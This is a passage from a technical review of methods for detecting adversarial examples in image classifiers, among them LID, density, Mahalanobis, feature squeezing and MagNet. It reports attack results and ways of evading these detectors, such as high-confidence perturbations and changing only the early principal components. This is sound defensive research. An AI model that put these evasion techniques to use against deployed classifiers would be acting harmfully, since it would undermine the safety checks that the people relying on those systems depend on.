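| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| | 20 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 42.0 | 28.5 |
| | 40 | 15.6 | 9.6 | 94.8 | 61.4 |
| EAD (elastic-net rule) | 0 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| | 20 | 18.2 | 9.6 | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| | 40 | 30.7 | 19.4 | 98.2 | 68.0 |

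*Percent of all transferred examples, calculated from the rates in Lu and colleagues.*

On CIFAR-10 at low κ, few examples get past the detector because few transfer. At κ = 0, all the Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, but there were only a few dozen of them. The detector does fail on MNIST at κ = 40, where nearly every EAD example fools the classifier and the detector misses about two thirds of them, even though it was trained on the same attack at the same confidence. The CIFAR-10 results at κ = 40 fall in between, with about 31% of EAD examples fooling the classifier and the detector missing roughly 63% of those.

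*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* reports a sharper drop on CIFAR-10, where the second model was almost identical to the target classifier but had one extra dropout layer. The LID detector caught 94.4% of PGD examples made on the target at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but only 2.8% of those made on the second model. At this setting it also flagged 1.8% of benign images, so it could hardly tell the transferred examples from benign ones. The review describes its test attacks as successful but doesn't report how many transferred examples fooled the target, so Lu and colleagues' problem may recur here.

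Transfer doesn't always hurt the detector. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, detection rose from 64% to 88%, and for PGD on MNIST at a limit of 32/255, it fell only from 79% to 73%. An example made on another model can end up anywhere relative to the target's class boundary, whatever κ the attacker chose. A detector that has learned where one attack's examples usually end up may therefore do better or worse on transferred examples than on those made on the target itself.

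### Why a confident mistake could look normal

At the softmax layer, simple arithmetic explains part of the failure. If only two labels matter and the wrong one leads by κ in the logits, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−κ)). That is 50% at κ = 0, about 99.995% at κ = 10, and within a few billionths of 100% at κ = 20. In the idealised batch from the earlier section, a benign image had a LID estimate of 0.45 and a barely misclassified one had 1.9. A confidently misclassified image lies next to the ten benign images of its wrong class and at a distance of about 1.41 from all the others, so its estimate is 0.40, slightly below the benign image's.

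The same thing may happen in the hidden layers. This is conjecture, but several findings make it plausible. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared activations in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images had moved away from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved close to real images of the target class. If the neighbours of such an image are mostly benign images of one class, spaced as they would be around a real image of that class, its LID will be normal too.

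An attack can also produce this similarity on purpose. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes work by Sabour and colleagues, who made slightly altered images whose hidden activations resemble those of a chosen image from another class. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that it is easy to find pairs of images that look completely different but have similar activations in the layer before the output. If two inputs had identical activations in a layer, they would have the same distances to every reference image and therefore the same LID there. Any other score computed from those activations alone would also be the same for both inputs.

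These papers show that adversarial inputs can have ordinary-looking neighbourhoods inside a network. They didn't measure LID, and they don't show that the high-confidence examples of Athalye and colleagues or Lu and colleagues have such neighbourhoods. Plotting LID layer by layer for increasing κ would be a fairly easy way to test whether they do.

Such a plot might well show a dip rather than a steady decline. At κ = 0 an example lies between classes, at moderate κ it lies among the benign images of the wrong class, and at very high κ it may lie beyond them, with a larger lead than benign images have. A dip would explain why Yang and colleagues found examples at κ = 50 easier to detect than the mixed examples, and why detection of Carlini-Wagner on MNIST fell to 31% at κ = 30 but recovered to 49% at κ = 40. It would also fit the high AUC that Ma and colleagues reported for BIM-b, which goes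 well past the boundary. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, since detection there doesn't recover up to κ = 40.

Yang and colleagues think middle layers should still contain traces of a high-confidence attack, because the activations drift gradually from those of the original image, layer by layer. Their detector, which measures how strongly individual pixels affect units in several layers, reached an AUC of 84.0% on the mixed examples, compared with 64.9% for LID. The network therefore still contained some of the information needed for detection, which the LID estimates did not capture.

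### "Not intended as a defense"

One reply to all of these failures is that Ma and colleagues didn't offer LID as a defence, as they told Athalye and colleagues. They also say in their paper that they ran the attacks with default settings and didn't look for the strongest version, and they leave variation in attack confidence to future work. In their list of contributions, they call the detector robust only to the "normal low confidence" version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its failure on high-confidence examples doesn't contradict that claim.

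The reply is fair on security, except that Ma and colleagues presented the failure of their informed attack as evidence of robustness. The attack failed because its search got stuck, so a reader could easily become more confident in the detector than that result justifies.

The reply works less well for the scientific claim. If LID is meant to characterise adversarial examples in general, it should still do so when one parameter of the attack changes. Ma and colleagues inferred from their transfer tests that the regions produced by different attacks have similar dimensional properties. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and the later experiments mostly support the second explanation. They still leave room for a weaker version of the original claim, because detectors trained on a known attack and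 confidence level reached AUCs of about 78–83% at κ = 30 and 40, but even this version depends on how much the reference batches contributed.

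## Other single scores: density, distance, uncertainty and confidence

LID detectors do badly when the classifier is about as confident about adversarial images as about benign ones. Most other single scores similarly assume that an attack leaves the input somewhere unusual. Some measure how confident the classifier is or how stable its answer is, and others measure how far the input lies from the training data.

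### Confidence and energy

The cheapest score is the classifier's own confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label:

p_max(x) = max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the logit for class c, and the detector flags inputs with a low p_max, the maximum softmax probability. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried a related score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's probabilities and equal probabilities for all n labels. It equals ln n + Σ p_c ln p_c, which is 0 when all labels are equally likely and ln n (about 2.3 for ten labels) when the classifier is certain. They point out that an attack that stops once the wrong label reaches about 50% is often easy to detect, because the top label for a benign image tends to have a higher probability.

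However, an attacker can usually control this number by accepting a larger perturbation. Hendrycks and Gimpel constrained their CIFAR-10 attack to keep the divergence close to the benign average. Without the constraint, every attempt succeeded, with an average L2 change of 0.43. When the divergence had to stay within one standard deviation of the benign average, 83% succeeded, with an average change of 1.38. Within a quarter of a standard deviation, 70% succeeded, with an average change of 2.82.

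The energy score uses the same logits but doesn't turn them into probabilities:

E(x) = −ln Σ_c exp(z_c)

The detector flags inputs with unusually high energy. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so energy depends on the overall size of the logits and p_max does not. The two are related by ln p_max = z_max + E, where z_max is the highest logit. If unfamiliar inputs produce small logits, the detector can flag them even when one label has a clear lead. But an attack that keeps raising the wrong label's logit also lowers the energy, which makes the input look more normal.

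Energy and p_max are also common baselines for a different task, detecting unattacked images that come from a different source than the training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports AUCs for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On image sets unlike CIFAR-10, energy reaches 91.2% and p_max 90.7%, and on more similar sets they reach 87.6% and 88.0%. These figures are weak evidence of how well the scores detect adversarial examples, because nobody optimised the images to raise the classifier's confidence. The next section describes attacks from 2026 that directly target confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance.

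### Density among the training images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compare each input with the training images of the class that the classifier assigns to it. Their kernel density score, up to a constant factor, is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where t is the predicted label, the sum runs over the set X_t of training images with that label, and φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. At σ = 1, an image at distance 1 contributes 0.37 and an image at distance 2 contributes 0.02. At σ = 10 the two contributions are 0.99 and 0.96, and at σ = 0.1 both are practically zero, so the score distinguishes near from far only if σ suits the spacing of the data.

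The detector flags low densities on the assumption that an attack gives an image the label t without making it resemble the images of class t. Feinman and colleagues tracked the density of a few MNIST digits through the steps of BIM. Density fell relative to the original class and rose relative to the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the step where the label changed. The score uses only the density for the predicted class, so an attack that continues past this step makes its example look more normal. Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that density may fail when an adversarial example lies very close to the training data of the wrong class.

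Carlini and Wagner found that the score detects their attack on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they compared the density of the original with that of the closest adversarial example they could find. The adversarial example had the higher density in 80% of cases. They suggest the detector is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and note that a similar classifier had already been effective against attacks on MNIST.

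The 80% compares each image with its own original, so it isn't an AUC, and reversing the threshold wouldn't necessarily produce a good detector. For example, if log densities vary between images with a standard deviation of 1 and the attack's effect varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average increase of 0.25 would give 80% of adversarial images a higher density than their originals. But a detector never sees the original, and flagging high densities in this example would give an AUC of only 57%.

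On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner still evaded the score with an informed attack, but the average L2 change they needed rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people can begin to notice the perturbation. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender used, succeeded with the same amount of change.

### Why two papers disagree about density on CIFAR-10

Ma and colleagues report an AUC of 91.35% for kernel density against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, whereas Carlini and Wagner found the same score useless against the same attack on the same dataset. A third test, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, helps to explain the difference. They used density combined with the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for their own detector.

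| | Ma and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 12-layer network, 84.6% accurate | ResNet, 91.5% accurate | 34-layer ResNet; DenseNet |
| Score | density | density | density and p_max |
| Direction | learned from labelled attacks | fixed, low density is suspicious | learned from labelled attacks |
| Result | AUC 91.35% | adversarial density higher in 80% of pairs | AUC 55.9% (ResNet), 58.7% (DenseNet) |

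*Tests of kernel density against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.*

Unlike a fixed rule, the logistic regression of Ma and colleagues can reverse the score, so their AUC would be 91.35% whether the attack raised or lowered the density. If the attack raised it, a detector that always flags low density would have had an AUC of 8.65%. The paper doesn't report which direction the regression learned.

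The learned direction can't be the whole explanation, because the regression in Lee and colleagues could also have reversed the sign, and it used a second score, but it still did little better than chance. The classifier probably matters more. Density did well only on the network used by Ma and colleagues, which was simpler and less accurate than the deeper networks where Lee and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner, found that it did poorly.

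The attacks may also have differed in strength. The average L2 change was 0.37 for Ma and colleagues, while Carlini and Wagner needed only 0.169 to fool their unprotected ResNet. If both used the same pixel scale, the examples of Ma and colleagues lay more than twice as far from their originals. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but neither result describes adversarial examples in general, since density can separate Carlini-Wagner examples from benign images on one network and fail to do so on another. Computing raw densities on both networks, with the same attack and a fixed direction, would show how much each difference contributes.

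### Disagreement under dropout

Feinman and colleagues added the dropout score for the cases that density misses. If ŷᵢ is the list of probabilities from the i-th of T dropout runs (they used T = 50), the score is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

where ȳ is the average of the T lists. U is 0 if every run gives the same probabilities. If a share q of the runs are certain of one label and the rest are certain of another, U = 2q(1 − q). With the 30 runs and the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used, a single run that switches completely to another label gives U = 0.064, enough to flag the image.

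Dropout variance has some theoretical support. Feinman and colleagues cite a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that training with dropout approximates a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. In that model, two points equally far from the training data can have very different uncertainties, so dropout variance may carry information that a distance lacks. Feinman and colleagues combined both scores in a logistic regression and reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, counting noisy images as benign.

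Of Feinman and colleagues' two scores, dropout variance detected adversarial examples better in Carlini and Wagner's tests against oblivious attackers. It caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, the dataset where density failed. Ma and colleagues also found a much higher AUC for dropout variance on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate alongside the 95%, so the CIFAR-10 result is hard to judge. As the first section described, their informed attack fooled the detector nearly every time.

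The score also needs a network with dropout. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of attacks and defences, considers this a drastic limitation, because batch normalisation had by then proved better than dropout at preventing overfitting.

### Weight on late principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel look for abnormal pixels instead of abnormal activations. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of training images varies, ordered from most to least variance. If C = UΛUᵀ is the covariance matrix of the training images, they convert a centred image x into

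w = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

This step, called whitening, divides the image's coefficient in each direction by the standard deviation of the training images in that direction. The score is the variance of the late entries of w, starting at the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and the 700th of 784 for MNIST. Benign images hardly vary in these directions, so even a small perturbation can stand out. If the standard deviation in one direction is 0.001, a change of 0.01 moves the whitened coefficient by 10.

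The results look excellent for a single score with no trained classifier. For FGSM, the AUC was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs). For an iterative attack, it was 100% on MNIST, 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. All FGSM examples on MNIST scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the benign average.

Carlini and Wagner traced this extreme figure to the blank borders of MNIST images. The dataset's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. The last 74 principal components are concentrated on these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. They make up most of the 85 coefficients the detector uses. Any attack that makes a border pixel slightly grey therefore produces an enormous score, and a speck of dust on a scanner would do the same. An attacker may be able to avoid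 this by leaving the border unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between benign images and their adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUCs of 92.8–100% were for an attack that changes images much more. Their FGSM shifts pixel values by 10/255, which gives an L2 change of about 2.2 if no values are clipped. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 0.169, about 13 times less, on a similar dataset and an unprotected network. Random noise as large as the FGSM change would also affect the late components, since it spreads evenly over all directions. Hendrycks and Gimpel compare adversarial images only with clean ones, so their test can't show whether the score responds to attacks or to noise.

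They tried to evade their own detector by requiring the variance to stay within one standard deviation of the benign mean. Their search found no adversarial examples on MNIST and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner succeeded by changing only the early components, which leaves the late ones unchanged. The first attempt therefore failed because that particular search was difficult, much as the informed attack on the LID detector did.

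Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a small network to reconstruct an MNIST image from ten numbers and the classifier's logits, and used the difference between the image and its reconstruction as a score. The logits of an adversarial image point to the wrong digit, which makes the reconstruction worse. The score's AUC was 96.2%.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues whiten the network's activations instead of the pixels. They compute the average activations μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and then score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

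M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of activations. A low M is suspicious. Suppose that the activations in a class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and 25 in the second, while the ordinary Euclidean distance is the same for both.

The score follows from a link between normal distributions and softmax classifiers. If the activations of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and all classes are equally common, the log probability of class c is, up to a constant,

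−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in comparisons between classes. The rest is a linear function of f, the form a softmax classifier uses for its logits. But the cancelled term helps to measure how far f lies from all the classes. Because the classifier lacks this term, it can be very confident about a point that resembles none of the classes, while M, which includes the term, can still detect such a point.

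To support the normality assumption, Lee and colleagues assign each image to its nearest class in Mahalanobis distance and show that this is about as accurate as using the softmax output. This is only indirect evidence, because good classification depends on the boundaries between classes, while detection depends on how activations are distributed far from the class averages.

The clearest single-score test uses unattacked images from a different dataset. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as the foreign dataset, M on the final features has an AUC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for p_max. At a false positive rate of 5%, M detects 54.5% of the foreign images and p_max detects 32.5%. Lee and colleagues then shift each input slightly in the direction that raises M, which helps separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and compute M at several layers. Together, these changes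 raise the AUC to 99.1% and detection to 96.4%.

For adversarial examples, the main results all use this larger version. As in the LID detector, a trained logistic regression combines the layers. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images for this training and compared their detector with LID and with the baseline of density and p_max. The experiments cover FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on two networks and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). In a second round, they trained the detectors only on FGSM and tested them on the other three attacks:

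| Detector | Mean AUC, trained on the attack tested | Mean AUC, trained on FGSM | Lowest AUC, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and p_max | 77.2 | 61.7 | 3.1 |
| LID | 87.4 | 76.3 | 55.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.9 | 89.7 | 72.2 |

*AUC in percent for BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner over all six combinations of network and dataset, calculated from the results of Lee and colleagues.*

The Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of the 24 tests with known attacks and in all 18 with unseen ones. Its performance fell by about 3 points on average when the attack was unseen, while LID's fell by 11. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, for example, LID fell from 96.9% to 55.8% on BIM, and the Mahalanobis detector from 96.9% to 96.4%. Both detectors combine layers in the same way, so the layer scores probably explain much of the difference, although only the Mahalanobis detector shifts its inputs.

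The baseline's AUC of 3.1% on BIM is a reversal like the one Ma and colleagues found for dropout variance. On the same CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the baseline reached 96.8% after training on BIM itself.

Detection remains weaker for attacks that stop near the class boundary. After training on FGSM, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on DeepFool ranged from 72.2% to 93.5%. The paper's introduction also overstates one result. It says the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner examples rose from 82.9% to 95.8% at 5% false positives, but the results table lists 82.2% and 95.8% as AUCs. Under the normal model from the first section, an AUC of 95.8% corresponds to a detection rate of about 79% at 5% false positives and 55% at 1%.

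### Tests on sets of inputs

All these scores judge one input at a time. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse and colleagues, who also proposed the eleventh class for adversarial digits, asked an easier question. Given one set of benign images and another set that is either all benign or all adversarial, can a statistical test tell which it is? Their main tool is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within each set with similarities between the sets:

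MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one set, y and y′ from the other, and k is a similarity measure such as the exponential in the density score. To decide whether the MMD is unusually large, the test pools the images, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and recomputes the MMD each time. If few random splits give an MMD as large as the original, the original sets probably come from different distributions. Grosse and colleagues report that the test detects adversarial examples with high confidence, even in small sets.

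Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test with their own attack and got the opposite result. The test failed to detect a set of 100 adversarial images on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with all 10,000 test images. They conclude that statistical tests won't detect adversarial examples without significant modification, since MMD is one of the most powerful tests available.

Their own dropout result limits this conclusion. If dropout variance separates most CIFAR-10 attacks from benign images, the two groups must follow different distributions, and a test on dropout variance would easily detect the difference. The failure of MMD therefore shows only that this version of the test missed it. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) disputes the negative verdict, as its title indicates, and *USAD* (2026) proposes uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection.

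Even a reliable set test would be hard to use as a filter, because it can't identify which images in a suspicious set are adversarial and it loses power quickly when attacks are rare. If a share q of a large set is adversarial, the squared MMD is q² times its value for a fully adversarial set. With one attack among 1,000 images, it is one millionth of that value.

### Newer scores from 2026

Lyons Keenan and colleagues test whether an input depends on the same parts of the network as a set of trusted images. They avoid using activations because an attacker can make them look normal. They take 2,000 small, noisy training steps, staying close to the trained parameters, and after each step they record the loss for the test image and for every trusted image. If two images rely on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together, so the basic score is the correlation between the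 test image's losses and those of the trusted images.

To a first approximation, this correlation measures how well two images' parameter gradients align, so the method is related to GradID. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues compute the loss with the trained model's predicted label, so unlike GradID, their method doesn't need the correct label.

They mainly study backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, and call the evidence on adversarial examples preliminary. For these, they use a version that needs all test inputs at once. It turns the correlations between all images, trusted and untrusted, into distances, then places the images on a low-dimensional map with UMAP, a method that tries to keep close points close together. The score is an input's average distance to its ten nearest trusted images on this map. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the AUC was 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack,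 0.888 for Square (the query-only attack in AutoAttack) and 0.880 for FGSM.

If the normal model holds, these AUCs correspond to detecting about 74% of PGD examples but only 25% of FGSM examples at a 1% false positive rate. Processing the test inputs together may also help the detector in a way that wouldn't carry over to rare attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write that anomalous inputs are easier to identify because they probably share internal mechanisms and therefore cluster together. A single adversarial image among thousands of benign ones would have no such cluster. The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, although about an eighth of the steps may be enough. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it alongside detectors that inspect activations and need less computation.

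Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, also use Mahalanobis distance, applying it to machine-written text, watermarks and factual errors in generated text as well as adversarial images. Lee and colleagues assume that all classes have the same covariance, but Zhang and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for each class, with part of its structure shared. They also make the estimates robust to bad data, for example by using only the subset of images whose activations vary least. They compute one distance per input and train a binary classifier on these distances.

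They compare this detector with LID and the original Mahalanobis detector on FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The detector matches or beats both in easier cases, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but does worse than the original Mahalanobis detector in harder ones, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues think estimating the covariance matrices becomes unstable with many classes and features, so they first reduce the number of features with a random projection. Instability is plausible on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, because a full covariance matrix for the 512 features in the last hidden layer of Lee and colleagues' ResNet has 131,328 distinct entries. Lee and colleagues can estimate their single shared matrix from all 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, this may matter more than describing each class separately.

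## Detectors that learn from attacks or compare predictions

The scores in the previous section are each based on a guess about what an attack disturbs, such as density, confidence or distance from the class averages. A defender can avoid guessing by training a network to distinguish example attacks from benign inputs. Other detectors process the same input in two ways and check whether the results agree, or combine several hand-made scores. All of these detectors compare one number to a threshold, but they vary widely in how much they depend on the attacks the defender collected.

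### Learning the difference from examples

The eleventh class for adversarial digits, described in the first section, comes from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Grosse and colleagues train a classifier, attack it, then train a new one on two thirds benign and one third adversarial images, with every adversarial image labelled as the extra class. On MNIST this lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98.0–98.8%, and the new network put about 0.5% of benign images in the extra class. It detected at least 99.8% of FGSM examples and 84% of JSMA examples.

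Those results are for attacks the network was trained on. A network trained on JSMA detected 77–99.6% of FGSM examples, depending on the size of the perturbation, but one trained on FGSM detected only 9.6% of JSMA examples. The method also failed on a collection of Android apps, where FGSM still fooled the retrained model about 92% of the time, although JSMA had to change an average of 5.8 features per app, up from 2.3.

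Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate binary network on benign and adversarial images. They report more than 99% accuracy and write that attackers would struggle to disguise their examples from this network.

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) attaches a small network to a hidden layer of the classifier to estimate, from that layer's activations, the probability that the input is adversarial. The classifier's weights stay fixed while this detector is trained, so classification accuracy doesn't drop. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate on an even mix of benign and attacked images for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, but DeepFool was easiest to detect from a later layer.

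Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on small perturbations also works on larger ones from the same attack, while one trained on large perturbations does poorly on small ones. But *MagNet* (2017) cites earlier results in which a detector trained on small perturbations flagged many benign images.

It is harder to predict whether a detector trained on one attack will detect others. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, but on ten classes of ImageNet they did well on all of them. In one ImageNet test, a detector trained on a weak L2 version of BIM was no better than chance, while one trained on a stronger version classified 78% of the same test set correctly. The weak attack therefore left traces that the first detector had not learned to find.

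### Retests with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors. They confirmed near-perfect detection of FGSM and JSMA, then trained and tested the detectors on their own attack. On MNIST, the extra class and the separate network each still detected about 98% of the attacks, but on CIFAR-10 they detected 70% at a 40% false positive rate. The detector of Metzen and colleagues, which had detected 99% of the simple attacks, detected 81% of Carlini and Wagner's at a 28% false positive rate, and this was the best version they could train.

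Under the normal model from the first section, holding false positives at 1% would cut the 70% to about 6% and the 81% to about 19%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detectors, and the detectors had trained on the same attack. MNIST may be easier because of its blank borders, which let the principal component score detect adversarial images. A network trained on attacked digits could easily learn to detect grey pixels there, though nobody seems to have checked whether these networks did.

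Carlini and Wagner also defeated all three detectors with informed attacks, which treat "adversarial" as one more label to avoid. Evading the separate network increased the average L2 change to the image by roughly 10% on MNIST and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10. Evading the hidden-layer detector increased it by 34%, but the original change was so small that the images still looked unaltered. Attackers without access to the trained hidden-layer detector could build their own and create examples that fooled it. Those examples also fooled the original detector 84% of the time, or 98% at higher confidence.

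This contradicts the robustness that Gong and colleagues report. Their attack evidently missed examples that a better search could find, as did the first informed attack on the dropout score.

### Comparing predictions

A comparison detector needs no attack examples to define its score. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) runs the classifier on the original image and a simplified copy, then measures how much the two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Simplifying should barely change the prediction for a benign image but should undo the attack on an adversarial one. Dropout variance is similar, but changes the network instead of the image.

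One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth. To store a pixel value between 0 and 1 with i bits, the method multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1. If an attack on MNIST raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0, so this method can remove even a large perturbation. The other simplifications smooth the image, either by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours or by averaging similar patches from a wider area. Median smoothing works especially well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

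Colour images need more bits to stay recognisable, so rounding can't simply erase the perturbation. With four bits, the levels are 0.067 apart, and rounding moves a typical CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 1.1. The Carlini-Wagner examples in *Feature Squeezing* differ from their originals by only about 0.3 on average. Rounding therefore acts more like a large change in no particular direction. A benign image usually keeps its predicted class after such a change, but an image that a tiny directed change pushed into the wrong class may leave that class.

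*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection accuracies of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. If the test used equal numbers of benign and adversarial images and the errors were split evenly between them, the CIFAR-10 detector would have wrongly flagged one benign image in eight.

Comparing predictions also prevents one attack that exploits the simplification. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly grey to a person but becomes any chosen black-and-white pattern when rounded to one bit. A system that classified only the rounded image would be easy to fool this way. Comparing its predictions for the rounded and original images reveals the attack, because the two images are very different.

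A wrong label can survive the simplification if the classifier assigns it with enough confidence, in which case both predictions agree and the score is low. *Feature Squeezing* argues that attackers would be limited in seeking such high confidence because larger perturbations may make an image unrecognisable. But *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that stronger settings of existing attacks readily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion. LID detectors also missed many high-confidence examples, even though they rely on neighbours and dimension, which feature squeezing does not use.

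#### MagNet's two kinds of score

MagNet simplifies images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. Its designers train it only on benign images, so it should rebuild these well and unfamiliar ones badly. The simplest score is the reconstruction error

‖x − ae(x)‖

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. MagNet uses both the L1 and the L2 version, to cover errors spread over many pixels as well as errors concentrated in a few. *MagNet* acknowledges that this score works less well when an adversarial example has a small reconstruction error, as an image close to its original often will.

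For these cases MagNet compares the classifier's predictions for x and ae(x) using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists of probabilities. It first divides the logits by a temperature T, because a change can be hard to detect when predictions are very confident. Suppose one of two labels has a logit 10 higher than the other's for x, but only 5 higher for ae(x). Its probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but with T = 10 it falls from 73% to 62%.

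If an input passes these tests, MagNet gives the classifier the rebuilt image instead of the original. The detector is meant to stop large perturbations and the reconstruction to repair small ones, so the whole system can still work when the detector misses many small perturbations. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds that MagNet is weak against attacks that keep the L1 distance small, such as EAD.

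#### Comparing layers

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a single network, based on the idea that an attack causes large changes in a few places. The method avoids running a second version of the image through the classifier, and the paper presents low overhead as a main advantage.

If attacks do behave like this, detection depends on how the defender combines the layers' scores. Suppose ten layers each give an independent score with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises one of those scores by 3. At a 1% false positive rate, a threshold on the average score catches about 8% of attacks, while one on the highest score catches about 47%. A defender using the highest score also doesn't need to know in advance which layer will change. Logistic regression, by contrast, learns fixed layer weights from the attacks in its training set.

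### Joining several scores

Different scores may catch different attacks, so *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) combines three of them in a detector called ENAD. The first two are LID and Mahalanobis distance. The third comes from a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around benign data and scores an input by its position relative to that boundary. ENAD computes all three scores at each of four layers and passes the 12 numbers to a logistic regression.

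Craighero and colleagues found many adversarial examples that only one of the three detectors caught, so there was something to gain from joining them. They used the same networks, datasets and attacks as Lee and colleagues. When the detectors had trained on the attack being tested, ENAD had the highest AUC in 22 of 24 cases, counting one tie. They then trained everything on FGSM and tested it on the other attacks:

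| Detector | Mean AUC, trained on the attack tested | Mean AUC, trained on FGSM | Lowest AUC, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 87.3 | 73.8 | 31.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.9 | 88.2 | 69.3 |
| One-class support vector machine | 93.3 | 90.3 | 75.1 |
| ENAD, all three | 94.9 | 87.1 | 60.3 |

*AUC in percent for BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner over six combinations of network and dataset, calculated from the results of Craighero and colleagues.*

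ENAD is the best of the four detectors on attacks it was trained on, but on new ones it falls behind two of its components. The support vector machine alone beats it in 11 of the 18 tests. In the worst case, BIM on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector reaches 98.1% and the support vector machine 95.8%, but LID drops to 31.5%, worse than chance, and ENAD reaches only 60.3%. ENAD's regression had learned how to weight each score from FGSM, and those weights were wrong for BIM.

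Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for unknown attacks may be difficult or even unfeasible, and suggest voting or averaging instead. They also expect that an attacker would struggle to evade three different scores at once, but they didn't test this. It isn't a safe assumption, because all three scores come from the same activations, and an attack that made those activations look ordinary would evade all three.

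### Training on attacks aimed at the detector

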